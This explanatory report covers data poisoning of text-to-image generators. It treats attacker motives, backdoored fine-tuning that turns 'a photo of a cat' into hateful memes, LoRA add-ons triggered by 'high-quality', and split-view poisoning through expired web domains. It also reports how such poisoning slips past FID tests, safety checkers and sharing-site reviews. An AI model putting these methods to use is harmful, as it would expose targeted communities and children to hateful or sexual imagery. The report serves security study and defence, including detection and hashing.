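# Who would poison image generators to produce disturbing content, and why

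## What the attack is and who might carry it out

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written request, or prompt. Its developers train it on many captioned pictures, and what it draws for a word depends on the pictures whose captions used that word. Someone who can tamper with the training can therefore change what the model draws for that word. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Yixin Wu and colleagues (2023) did this to a public model. After they altered it, the prompt "a photo of a cat" returned a hateful meme. In some cases, as few as five doctored examples were enough.

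Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. People could do this for many reasons, but here the aim is to make an image generator produce hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise upsetting images in response to a benign prompt, meaning one that asks for nothing offensive. This is an odd thing to do because the victim may be a stranger, the attacker may never see the image, and there is no obvious way to make money from it.

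### How a word gets its picture

Stable Diffusion v2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes how its developers trained it. The training software compresses a captioned picture into a smaller grid of numbers and adds random noise. The model receives the noisy grid and the caption, and predicts the noise. The software compares this prediction with the noise it added, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. The first stage of training repeated this for 550,000 steps, with 2,048 pictures in each.

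The caption helps because it narrows down what lies under the noise. When the caption contains "cat", guesses that include fur and pointed ears are more accurate than those that don't, and after enough examples the weights link the word to those shapes. Training doesn't check whether the captions are true. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

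An attacker can exploit this by adding images with false captions to the training data. Stanley Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, give the example of statues captioned as cats. On each such pair, the model's error falls when it predicts a statue, so each correction shifts what it associates with the word "cat" slightly towards statues. One false pair among many true ones has almost no effect, but the attacker only has to outweigh the correctly captioned images for that one word, and there may be few enough of them to make this possible. The mechanism is the same if the attacker uses hateful cartoons instead of statues.

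Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, uses the same corrections. A business might fine-tune a model to learn its house style, or a hobbyist might do it to teach the model what one particular dog looks like. A set of only twenty pictures has few accurate examples to counteract the false ones. That is a large part of why a handful of false examples can be enough in fine-tuning, while the same handful scattered across the web would probably do nothing.

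### Clever prompts and dirty data

Most stories about image generators producing prohibited images don't involve poisoning. Many describe jailbreaks, in which a user seeking such an image finds a wording that gets past the restrictions. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as misuse, and separates attacks on a model during training from attacks on a finished model in use. Yixin Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish "passive" exploitation, in which a prompt brings out something already in the model, from "proactive" generation, in which someone has changed the model beforehand. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't affect the images other users get.

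Offensive material that a model learned without an attacker's involvement is harder to distinguish from poison. Stability AI acknowledges that LAION-5B, the web-scale image collection that was the source of Stable Diffusion v2's training data, contains adult, violent and sexual content. The developers filtered out explicit pornography before training, but material that slips through such a filter may occasionally appear in response to an innocent request.

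In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They trained the same model seven times, varying the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 9.6%, and gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts written to draw out unsafe images. On the adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 29.2% with the most. It stayed around 1% on the safe prompts regardless of the training data, which is about the automatic judge's error rate.

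The captions probably explain the difference. A violent picture with an accurate caption teaches a model to draw violence when someone asks for it, while a poisoned image-caption pair attaches the picture to an unrelated word. So if a model repeatedly produces the same hateful image for one harmless word, that looks more like tampering than dirty data.

This evidence is limited. The experiment used one family of models, trained mainly on AI-generated pictures, and an average over a thousand safe prompts could hide a single word with disturbing associations. Well-intentioned fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on pictures that all four of their automatic judges had rated safe, the unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% across the whole test, nine-tenths of which was adversarial. If a company's generator starts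 producing disturbing images after an update, the cause may be sabotage or an engineer's innocent change. Attribution requires establishing whether the cause was deliberate and who was responsible, and a screenshot can't show either.

### Three ways in

An attacker can change the training, or the trained model itself, in three places: the pictures developers collect from the web, the fine-tuning a supplier or employee does, and the model files people share publicly.

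**Images from the web.** In principle, anyone who can put a picture online could get it into a model's training data. Stanley Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 well-known models. Ten came with some account of their training data, and the developers of nine of those said explicitly that they had used images from the internet. NIST names scraping from public sources as a reason such models are vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can also buy a lapsed web domain to gain control of pictures that a dataset already lists, though not of their captions.

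The plan tends to fail because of the captions. Older models learned from whatever text accompanied a picture on its web page, including false captions. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every model in the survey with a documented captioning method has learned from captions written by another AI system that looks at the picture. If an attacker posts a picture of a statue labelled "cat", the captioner will write "statue". *LLaDA-Image* (2026) generates captions from the image alone, then uses an AI model to check each caption against its picture and discard those that describe things that aren't there.

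Developers still train on some web captions, however. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting roughly 5 billion public images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and AI-generated pictures. The developers deliberately added no further filter at that stage, though some of their sources had already screened for sexual content. When a picture has both an original and an AI-written caption, training uses the original one time in five. A false original caption would therefore still have some influence on the model, though an attacker would be very unlikely to succeed.

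An attacker can also get the captioner to write the false caption itself. Stanley Wu and colleagues did this by altering pictures in ways too faint for a person to notice. Models trained on the results gave the wrong image for the chosen word 94% to 99% of the time, and the method also worked on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft in more than 73% of attempts. The researchers assumed an attacker with ordinary consumer graphics hardware and a way to slip a small number of pictures into the collection. Nearly anyone can post pictures on the web, but the attacker also needs some expertise and can't control which company trains on the pictures or when.

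**Fine-tuning by a supplier or employee.** Training a large model is expensive, so companies often take a finished one and pay an outside firm to adapt it. In one of the two scenarios described by Yixin Wu and colleagues, that firm is malicious. It controls the whole fine-tuning process and can choose both the disturbing image and the prompt that will produce it, called the targeted prompt. An employee with the right permissions could do the same.

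MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists several methods under *Poison AI Model*, including further fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights. Another entry, *Data*, includes the outside services that companies hire to label private datasets, where an attacker could alter the labels. This adds a few more possible attackers, but the group is still small, and most people in it have a contract and a login.

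*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) points out that if someone checks the training data, they are likely to find crude mismatches between picture and text and filter them out. Such checks protect a company against a bad labelling service, but much less against a supplier that does both the checking and the training and hands over only the finished model.

**Model files shared with the public.** The last method is to alter a model privately and then give it away. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers attackers who upload new poisoned models, or poisoned copies of existing ones, to a public registry. Individuals have access to the tools for this. For example, Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026) is a compact open model that runs in about 18 to 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, and its developers made it small partly so that others could adapt it cheaply.

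The attacker also doesn't have to offer a whole model. Many users download separate parts from the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. These parts include text encoders, which turn a prompt into numbers, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could upload altered ones. People who fine-tune open models on their own machines also share datasets with each other, and *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) treats this as a way for an attacker to spread poisoned examples.

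Although an attacker has complete control over the file they publish, they have almost no control over who chooses it from among thousands of others. To target the maker of a particular app, the attacker must publish something the app maker wants, and it must behave well enough in testing to be kept until launch.

### The suspects

Yixin Wu and colleagues set out a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can control. It covers two of the harms people fear: damage to the reputation of a company that unknowingly runs a poisoned model, and an attack on a community. People also suspect trolls, activists and people who target children. These possible attackers would not all want the same thing from a poisoned model, and their aims affect how each would have to carry out the attack.

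Someone trying to damage a company, perhaps a rival or an employee with a grudge, wants the public to see its image generator produce something vile, and any offensive picture would do. The poison has to go undetected in the company's own tests and then take effect when customers use the product, preferably customers who will post screenshots.

A person targeting children might want to expose them to sexual or violent images, or to alarm their parents. The difficulty is getting a poisoned model into a product that children use. A poisoned file on a hobbyist site would reach them only if a children's app happened to use it, whereas an insider at the app's supplier could choose prompts that children are likely to type as the triggers for disturbing images.

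Trolls want a reaction and care little who it comes from. Because they want to be noticed, they can be careless about secrecy and about side effects, meaning disturbing output on requests they never targeted. They also have little reason to use a slow or technical method if a quick one gets the same reaction.

Activists usually have a quarrel with the developer, for example over scraping artists' work without permission or over AI itself. They could pursue it by spoiling the model or making scraped data expensive to clean, without causing the model to produce disturbing images. Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing, takes a similar approach. An activist who wanted to shock ordinary users would need some further motive.

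The hate group's motive fits the method most closely. It would choose a meme that insults a particular community and attach it to a prompt that members of that community are likely to use. In an example from Yixin Wu and colleagues, an attacker targeting Jewish users picks a request for a traditional head covering. Everyone else gets normal pictures, so the service's owner has little reason to investigate. The group needs patience and a model that its targets will use. It also has to accept that fewer people will see the message if the attack is better hidden.

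### What would count as a documented case

A documented case is a public record of a deliberate change to a model's training, made outside research, that caused disturbing output from benign prompts. This excludes laboratory attacks, jailbreaks, models that learned to produce disturbing output by accident, and sabotage that only reduced a model's performance. It also excludes anything a company discovered and kept to itself, so the actual number of cases may be higher than the documented number.

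Some real events are worth examining even if they might fail that test, because each is the nearest known match to one of the suspicions. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the case of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, are the nearest matches for sabotage of a company. A school art tool that produced sexualised images is the nearest match for the fear for children, and Nightshade and a project named Poison Fountain are the nearest for activists. For trolls and tampered downloads, it is the malware that a group called NullBulge aimed at users of open image generators. Two studies test how easy the attack would be. One is the experiment with the cat, which used the kind of image a hate group would choose. The other is a study of expired web domains, which included a search for signs that anyone had already used them to poison image datasets.

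## Hateful memes from "a photo of a cat": a laboratory attack

Yixin Wu and colleagues posted the first version of the cat experiment in October 2023 and presented the final one at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in August 2025. Other researchers had already poisoned image generators, either to stop them from drawing certain things properly or to plant a secret trigger that someone would have to add to the prompt. Wu and colleagues wanted an everyday prompt to be enough to produce a hateful meme. They also wanted the altered model to behave normally otherwise, since no company would launch a generator that drew hateful cartoons for every prompt.

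### Memes captioned as cats

The team started with Stable Diffusion v2 and four memes: Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature; Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that the far right took up; and the less widely known Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, the researchers gathered near-copies from an archive of posts on the message board 4chan and captioned each one "a photo of a cat". They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these mislabeled images, then asked each copy 100 times for a photo of a cat. They also ran the experiment with "dog" in place of "cat".

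They scored the results with another AI model, BLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Pictures that look alike get similar lists. The researchers measured how similar each of the 100 outputs was to the original meme and averaged the scores, so a set of perfect copies would score 100%.

A score of 77% therefore doesn't mean that 77 of the 100 pictures were hateful. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because even very different pictures get BLIP scores well above it. Wu and colleagues give two comparisons in the slides for their conference talk. The untouched model's pictures of cats scored 62.23% against its pictures of trucks. Pictures of cats scored 86.67% against other pictures of cats.

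With only five Happy Merchant images, the outputs averaged 77.31% similarity to the meme, whose highest score was 81.34%. Pepe the Frog reached only 52.85% with five images. Some of those outputs showed ordinary cats and others showed cartoonish ones, so a user might have dismissed them as a quirk of the generator. With 20 images, all four memes were clearly visible in the outputs. With 50, the cats' ears and whiskers had almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that the model learns some visual features more easily than others, but they didn't investigate why the memes differed.

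The figure of five images comes from tests in which the false pairs made up the entire fine-tuning set. Later tests mixed in some honest images, but never more than ten. A contractor who also had to teach the model a client's house style would need to mix the poison with many genuine images, and the experiment doesn't show how many memes that would take.

The experiment does show that an attacker needs hardly any material. The memes were already online, every caption was the same sentence, and the researchers used the model's recommended fine-tuning settings. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for a legitimate purpose could probably carry out the basic version of the attack.

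### Damage to dogs, trucks and airplanes

The basic version also did a lot of visible damage. The researchers measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common test of a generator's overall quality. They had the model draw one picture for each of 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. FID compares the drawings as a group with the original photographs, based on their typical features and how much those features vary. A lower score is better, and the score rises if a model starts drawing cartoons where it should draw kitchens and buses.

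The untouched model scored 40.404. After fine-tuning on 20 Happy Merchant images, it scored 91.853, the worst result for any of the four memes at that number. The score worsened with more poisoned images, rising in one series from 46.80 with five to 160.26 with fifty. Similarity to the meme also rose with more images, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The researchers settled on 20 as a compromise.

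The pictures showed why the scores were poor. A model that had learned to draw the Happy Merchant for "cat" also drew something like it for "dog", although no dog had appeared in its fine-tuning. Its pictures of trucks and airplanes changed too.

This happens because the model turns each prompt into numbers and then uses the same weights to draw the picture, whatever the prompt was. Fine-tuning that changes the response to "cat" will therefore also change the response to other prompts, especially those the model treats as similar. To measure similarity, the researchers had the untouched model draw 100 pictures for each prompt and compared the sets. In Wu and colleagues' slides, the similarity to cats is 74.57% for dogs, 66.72% for airplanes and 62.23% for trucks. The side effects followed the same order. Even trucks, which have little in common with cats to a person, were apparently similar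 enough in the model's pictures for the damage to spread.

A matching order across only three other objects doesn't prove the cause, but a further experiment gives better support. The researchers added one correctly captioned photo of a dog to the 20 memes captioned as cats. The resulting model drew dogs when asked for dogs, and it also drew proper trucks and airplanes, even though the fine-tuning set contained neither. The FID for Happy Merchant fell from 91.853 to 49.375, and for the other three memes it ended between 40.432 and 42.611, close to the untouched model's score. "A photo of a cat" still produced the meme, though its similarity score fell by 5.39%.

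When the team added ten pictures of cartoon cars instead of pictures of a dog, the repair failed. Requests for dogs still produced pictures with 80.16% similarity to Happy Merchant. This fits the explanation, because corrections seem to spread between similar concepts much as the damage does, and cartoon cars are not much like dogs.

With the one clean image included, the attack also still worked after small changes to the setup. The prompts "an image of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" worked about as well as the sentence used in fine-tuning. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion gave similarity scores of 82.37% and 79.70%. The researchers also replaced the meme with images of naked women. The sample outputs show that this worked, but the researchers give no similarity score.

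Even the repaired Happy Merchant model scored about nine points worse than the original on FID. A company that had the original file and ran the same test might notice. But if a stranger had supplied the model and claimed to have improved it, the company might attribute a small difference to those changes.

A normal score wouldn't be much reassurance either. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied a different attack, which alters the part of the model that reads the prompt. The attacker ties a secret character to black-and-white photography, so that adding it to a prompt should produce that style. After the change, a request for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the secret character produced a colour image. Chen and Zhu argue that overall scores miss such faults because few prompts in a general test set are close to the attacker's target. A sample of 2,000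 everyday captions might not mention a kippah, the Jewish head covering in the researchers' main example, or anything like one. An attack on that word could spoil requests for several related things while barely changing the average, and the people making those requests would be the first to notice.

Wu and colleagues found that an attacker can also reduce the damage by targeting a prompt that already describes the meme, though this limits the choice of prompts. The model then needs much less poisoning. With five Pepe images, "cartoon frog" gave 84.86% similarity, while "dog" gave 49.32%. The FID was 43.393, only about three points above the original.

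This is a bad tradeoff for a hate group. A person who asks for a cartoon frog and gets Pepe may be annoyed, but still gets a cartoon frog. The attack does the most harm when the picture is a shock, and on this evidence a shocking mismatch takes more poisoned data and causes more side effects than an obvious match.

### Who controls the fine-tuning

The attack assumes that the attacker has "full control of the fine-tuning procedure", including how long training lasts and whether to discard a failed attempt and start again. Adding the single clean dog picture also requires this control, because the attacker has to notice the side effects and choose a picture to correct them.

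A malicious contractor would have this control, but the client would know who did the work, so it would have few suspects if customers later started receiving antisemitic cartoons. A hate group would also need a member at the right firm, and that firm would need a client whose product the targeted community uses.

Someone who uploads models to a public site has the same control and can use a false name. Wu and colleagues' slides show this attack in four steps: the attacker alters a model, uploads it, a service builder downloads it, and a user receives the hateful image. The researchers carried out the first step and imitated the last by entering the prompts themselves. They didn't test whether a service builder would choose the altered model.

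To show that the route is realistic, the researchers cite what they call a "real-world incident", in which someone altered a language model to repeat a false fact and put it on Hugging Face. This was a demonstration by the security company Mithril Security. It showed that the site would host an altered model, but it isn't an example of an attacker trying to hurt anyone, and it provides little evidence about whether a business would build a product on one.

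The sharing sites do help an attacker hide. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how strangers repeatedly fine-tune, merge and re-upload open models, and how people who download the results usually can't verify how they were changed. A poisoned model could therefore reach a company through several innocent people. But Wang and colleagues also note that when different parties plant hidden behaviours in one model, the changes can interfere with each other and make the earlier ones less reliable.

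Most people who might want to try this attack lack the control it requires. People who post pictures or buy old web addresses don't run the training, and customers who type prompts into a commercial generator can't change its weights.

That last limit also stopped the researchers from testing closed models such as OpenAI's DALL-E, which outsiders can use only through the company's service. Wu and colleagues believe the attack would work on these models because they also turn a prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. This is technically plausible, but the attacker would need to be an employee or supplier with access to the training, which could make the attack much harder to carry out.

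### Smaller files, less control

Two attacks published in 2026 reduce what an attacker has to control. Both use LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing model a new style or subject. Users load the add-on alongside the model they already have, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to replace it.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, hid their attack in add-ons for artistic styles such as oil painting and pixel art. Ordinary requests produced pictures in the expected style. When a request included the phrase "high-quality", the model produced nudity, violence, gore or other disturbing content in about 75% to 88% of tests, depending on the style and the type of image. Many people add that phrase hoping for a better picture, so the attack could reach users who had done nothing unusual.

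The same experiments suggest that crude poisoning often fails when the file also has to be useful. In a simpler test, the researchers tried to make "a cool car" produce a cat, a dog or a plane while "a car" still produced a car. Poisoned examples made up 30% of the training set. A LoRA add-on trained in the standard way produced the wrong object only about 5% of the time, because the two associations conflicted. A specially designed training method raised this to 99.8%. A LoRA has much less room for new associations than a full model, so the comparison with Wu and colleagues' experiment is loose. Still, the low success rate of standard training is a reason not to assume that five memes would work as well in a file that must also satisfy its users.

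In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made poisoned add-ons, assuming an attacker with only consumer hardware, and used fewer than 20 images for some of them. They also uploaded their files to the sharing sites Civitai and LibLib, a step the cat experiment left out. All the files passed the sites' checks, which look at preview images and don't search the weights for hidden behaviour. The researchers kept the poisoned files private and deleted them afterwards. These files carried only brand logos and phishing links, because the sites' rules ruled out tests with sexual material. In a separate pilot, benign-looking variants of popular add-ons gained more than 100 downloads in 24 hours, which suggests that attracting a few hobbyists may not be hard but doesn't show that a company would use such a file.

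Chen and colleagues planted sexual and bloody images in laboratory versions of image generators, but the images appeared only in response to a secret password that an ordinary user would be very unlikely to type by accident. They mention harm to the platform as a possible motive, and also suggest that the attacker could sell the password to people who want pornography. Selling the password is a more obvious way to make money than showing the images to people who don't want them.

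### Why a hate group might do it

In Wu and colleagues' kippah example, the hateful image would be Happy Merchant. The researchers chose not to build this version, in case someone copied the result, and used cats and dogs instead. The study therefore doesn't show how well the kippah version would work, or whether it would also spoil requests for other hats and religious clothing.

A hate group might like the idea because the victim would see no sender to blame. When someone posts a meme on social media, other users can recognise it as an attack, block the account and ask a moderator to remove the post. A poisoned generator would show the meme to a Jewish user who had asked for something connected with their own religion, and it would appear to come from a company they had chosen to use. In most misuse of image generators, somebody also has to spread the hateful picture after making it. A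 poisoned generator would deliver the picture itself for as long as the model stayed in use.

The attack has problems as propaganda, however. Its only audience is the person at the screen, and the group may never learn whether anyone saw the image. The group can also choose which words to target, but not who types them. Many Jewish users will never ask for a picture of a kippah, while a teacher preparing a lesson on world religions might. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone outside the targeted community may see nothing wrong with the image until they recognise its meaning. The attack might still appeal to a group that wanted to frighten people and could tolerate this uncertainty, but it would be of little use to one that wanted recruits or attention.

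The company that runs the model could also lose its users' trust as a result of the attack, though the attacker in the researchers' design doesn't have to want this. For a saboteur who did, side effects such as memes turning up for dogs and trucks would be a problem before launch, because they would give the attack away, but useful after launch, because they would offend more customers and lead to more screenshots. The saboteur would therefore look for a prompt that customers use often but testers are unlikely to try. "A photo of a cat" is a bad choice because it's one of the first things a tester might type.

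### Getting past a company's checks

As well as checking the model, a company can filter each image before the user sees it. Many services do this, but some filters perform poorly on hateful memes. Wu and colleagues report that the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion classed Pepe the Frog as safe. Another classifier was more than 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. These filters mostly learn to recognise things that almost everyone considers unsafe, such as explicit sex, while a hateful meme can look like a harmless cartoon to anyone who doesn't know its history.

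This gives the hate group an advantage over someone who wants a generator to produce pornography or gore. Existing filters catch explicit images more easily, and a company that serves children has an obvious reason to use a strict filter. The experiment didn't test the poisoned model behind a working service's filters, so its results don't show how many images of either kind would get through.

The researchers did fine-tune a poisoned model, as an unsuspecting company might. They used ten new pictures to teach it that "a photo of a cartoon automobile" should give a racing car like the one in the film *Cars*. The model learned the car, but when asked for a cat it still produced images with more than 75% similarity to Happy Merchant. A business that customised a poisoned model might therefore pass the poison on to its customers, although ten pictures is a very light customisation.

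If a company does suspect an attack, Wu and colleagues recommend comparing outputs with known memes, training a classifier to recognise them, and collecting complaints from users. Once the company has identified a bad prompt, it can fine-tune the model on that prompt with proper pictures. The researchers didn't test these defences. The comparison and the classifier also depend on an up-to-date list of memes, because hate groups keep making new ones.

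The experiment might not reflect how people really use image generators. Its prompts were short and named one object. Adding an adjective made little difference, with "a photo of a popular cartoon frog" scoring 83.49%, against 82.47% without the adjective. But people often ask for whole scenes, such as a grandfather in a kippah reading to two children by a window, and the experiment did not test whether the meme would replace the scene, appear somewhere in it or vanish. Software did all the scoring and no members of a targeted community took part, so the study has no evidence about whether they would recognise the imperfect copies or how they would react.

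Their reactions would also affect how long the attack lasted. If the first person to see the meme reported it, a company that took the report seriously could withdraw the model that day. If people assumed it was a random mistake by the generator and tried again, the poison could stay in place for months.

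## Expired web domains and a search for real attacks on image datasets

The cat experiment only works for someone who runs the fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied an attacker who has no access to the training but changes pictures on the web after a dataset has listed them. They also looked for real cases of this attack and found none, though they could have missed some. Their search is the most direct evidence there is on real attacks against image datasets.

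### Links instead of pictures

LAION-400M, a widely used dataset, consists of 408 million captions, each paired with the web address of a picture. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses. Maintainers publish only links because the pictures would take up too much space (several hundred terabytes for the larger LAION-5B) and because distributing copies of other people's images raises copyright and privacy problems.

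The list stays the same after publication, but the pictures at its addresses may change. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the owner of an address can replace the picture there or take it down. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can take it over and decide what every old address on it returns. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainers saw one picture and later downloaders get another.

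The caption is part of the list, so the attacker can't change it. Someone who wants to attach a hateful meme to the word "cat" has to find lapsed domains that used to host pictures of cats. This isn't hard, because the list is public and anyone can search its captions.

Criminals already exploit lapsed domains in other ways. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign, reported in 2022, in which someone re-registered the domain of a web analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from the domain, and the new owner used it to steal card details. Some people therefore look for abandoned domains and know how to exploit them, but they can't sell spoiled images as they can stolen card numbers.

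### What $60 buys

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted a domain as expired if all their lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. About 0.71% of LAION-400M's pictures were on expired domains. The share was 1.04% for CC3M, a 2018 collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, and 6.48% for a 2010 set of celebrity faces. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

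The researchers then ranked the available domains by how many pictures an attacker would get from each per dollar. At July 2023 prices, they estimated that $60 a year or less would buy at least 0.01% of each dataset, although they qualified this with "often" in the caption of their cost chart. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is roughly 40,000 pictures.

That price is for the cheapest pictures, regardless of subject. Forty thousand of them might cover thousands of subjects and include very few pictures of cats. An attacker targeting one particular word would have to choose domains by the captions of their pictures, and would probably pay more for each useful picture.

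The attack also depends on people still downloading from the list. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived over twelve months. They answered every request with an error message, so they didn't poison anything. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's listed pictures under their control, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests to their domains. By this strict measure, people downloaded CC3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The logs don't record who these people were or what they trained, and possibly none of them trained a commercial image generator.

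### A test on a different kind of model

Carlini and colleagues tested whether so few pictures could have any effect by poisoning their own copy of LAION-400M and training a version of CLIP on it. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It can't generate pictures, so the experiment didn't test an image generator.

For a word such as "apple", the researchers chose 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and came from domains an attacker could buy. They replaced these pictures with copies of one unrelated picture, which changed about 0.00025% of the dataset. After training, they showed the model the unrelated picture and had it choose the best label from a list of 1,000 object names. The attack worked for six of the ten words they tried.

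In a second test, they took ten harmless pictures and used each one to replace 1,000 pictures whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe. The safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP, and when it used the poisoned version of CLIP, it classed nine of the ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The domains for each test would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

These results probably make the attack look easier than it would be against an image generator. CLIP had to match the attacker's picture to a word, and almost everything it had learned about that picture was false. A generator has to produce a picture for the word "apple", and it has been trained on many pictures of real apples. The researchers estimate that $1,000 would buy at least 0.05% of LAION-400M. If apples are spread evenly across the dataset, an attacker who spent that much might face about 2,000 real apples for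 every false one. In the cat experiment, the memes competed with at most ten unpoisoned pictures.

Rare words would be easier to target. If a shop that sold kippahs let its domain lapse, a hate group might gain control of a large share of all the pictures with "kippah" in the caption by buying that one domain. The CLIP test doesn't show whether that would be enough to change what a generator draws.

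### The search for real attackers

When an attacker buys a domain and swaps its pictures, both the pictures and the domain's owner have changed since the dataset came out. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both changes, using public registration records to find when each domain had last changed hands.

The researchers had two ways to detect a changed picture. One was to compare hashes, short codes calculated from each file. Any change to a file gives it a different hash, so this method catches every change, but it also flags photos that a website has merely resized. The other was to use CLIP to measure how similar the old and new pictures looked. This ignores most trivial changes, but a skilled attacker could alter a picture while keeping the similarity high.

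For CC3M, the researchers had the original pictures. They checked the domains that hosted more than ten of them, and the similarity test found one domain with both traces. It belonged to a squatter, someone who buys abandoned domains for profit, and it returned an advertisement whenever anyone requested a picture. The hashes flagged two more domains that still belonged to their original owners. Their registrations had lapsed for a while, and the sites had saved their pictures in a different format.

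The squatter had done nearly everything a poisoner would do, since anyone who downloaded CC3M at that time would have received adverts with captions describing something else. The squatter presumably wanted to show adverts to people and wasn't thinking about AI.

LAION-400M was much harder to search. The researchers compared the dataset as it stood in November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They no longer had the original picture files, so they could use only the similarity test. By August, 183 million pictures had changed, or about 45% of the dataset, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. Many still had the same owner, were for sale or had redacted records.

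### What the search could have missed

The CC3M result is fairly strong for that one dataset because the search covered every domain with more than ten pictures. An attacker could have used smaller domains, but would have had to buy many of them.

The LAION-400M result is much weaker, because the researchers checked only a few thousand domains, about 0.1% of those with changed pictures. Even if they had picked 3,000 at random and would have recognised any attack, finding none would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 4,200 malicious domains among the 4.2 million. Checking the 700 most changed domains helps, because an attacker who wanted to change as many pictures as possible would probably control one of them. But an attacker targeting a single word might change only a few hundred pictures and so not rank near the top.

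The search also looked only for new owners, so it would have missed someone who hacked a website or an angry artist who replaced the pictures on their own site with something vile. An attacker could also have swapped the pictures between April and August and then restored the originals.

A similarity test should detect when a hateful meme replaces a photo of a cat, because the two images look nothing alike. Some poisoning methods rely on alterations too faint to see, which the test might miss, but these are less of a concern here.

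The search's biggest weakness may be its timing. The last download was in August 2022, the year Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public, and Carlini and colleagues didn't publish their method until 2023. Most of the people who now have a reason to attack image generators, including artists whose work the developers used without permission, had little time to become angry before the downloads ended. No one seems to have published a repeat of the search with newer data.

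### Birthday cakes and illegal pictures

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) have since examined real data using a method that finds poisoned pictures without knowing what they look like, described in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They train a CLIP model on the suspect dataset and see where it places each picture relative to the others. Poisoned pictures tend to have fewer close neighbours than ordinary ones because there are so few like them.

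They first tested the method on poison they had planted themselves. One attack, similar to the "apple" test, attached a single picture to many captions containing the word "banana". With one of two model designs, the method ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one 99.96% of the time.

They then ran it on CC3M without adding any poison and looked through the pictures it ranked most unusual. Some were notices reading "this image is no longer available", still attached to the captions of the pictures they had replaced. These notices had entered the data the same way split-view poison does, but by accident.

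The researchers also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that laboratory attacks on CLIP have needed. To find out whether the pictures had affected their model, the researchers reconstructed a visual pattern that it associated with the cake. When they added the pattern to unrelated photos, the model classified the photos as the cake 92.38% of the time. With a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset, the figure was 98.92%.

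Huang and colleagues call this an unintentional backdoor. They didn't trace where the pictures came from, but it's hard to see why anyone would want to make a model detect birthday cakes everywhere. The case shows that an unusual association as large as a deliberate attack can enter a popular dataset, and models trained on similar data, without anyone reporting it for years. The number of copies also can't prove intent. If the 798 pictures had been hateful memes, many people would have assumed an attack, even though the same meme can spread across hundreds of websites without anyone thinking about training data.

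This wasn't a complete search either. Because of dead links, the researchers could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's 3.3 million pictures, and they checked only the highest-ranked ones by eye.

A much larger scan looked instead for child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected material of this kind. LAION (2024), the non-profit that maintains the dataset, withdrew it and compared its hashes with about 16 million hashes of known illegal material from child protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links and released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. LAION attributes the problem to its original filters, which had missed the links. The scan could detect only material already on the organisations' lists, so it couldn't have found a hateful cartoon or a picture of gore.

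### Hashes and why people skip them

LAION had those hashes ready because Carlini and colleagues had told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness and recommended publishing a hash for each picture. Someone who downloads a dataset can then hash each picture they receive and discard any that don't match. Six of the datasets now provide hashes, including CC3M and LAION-400M.

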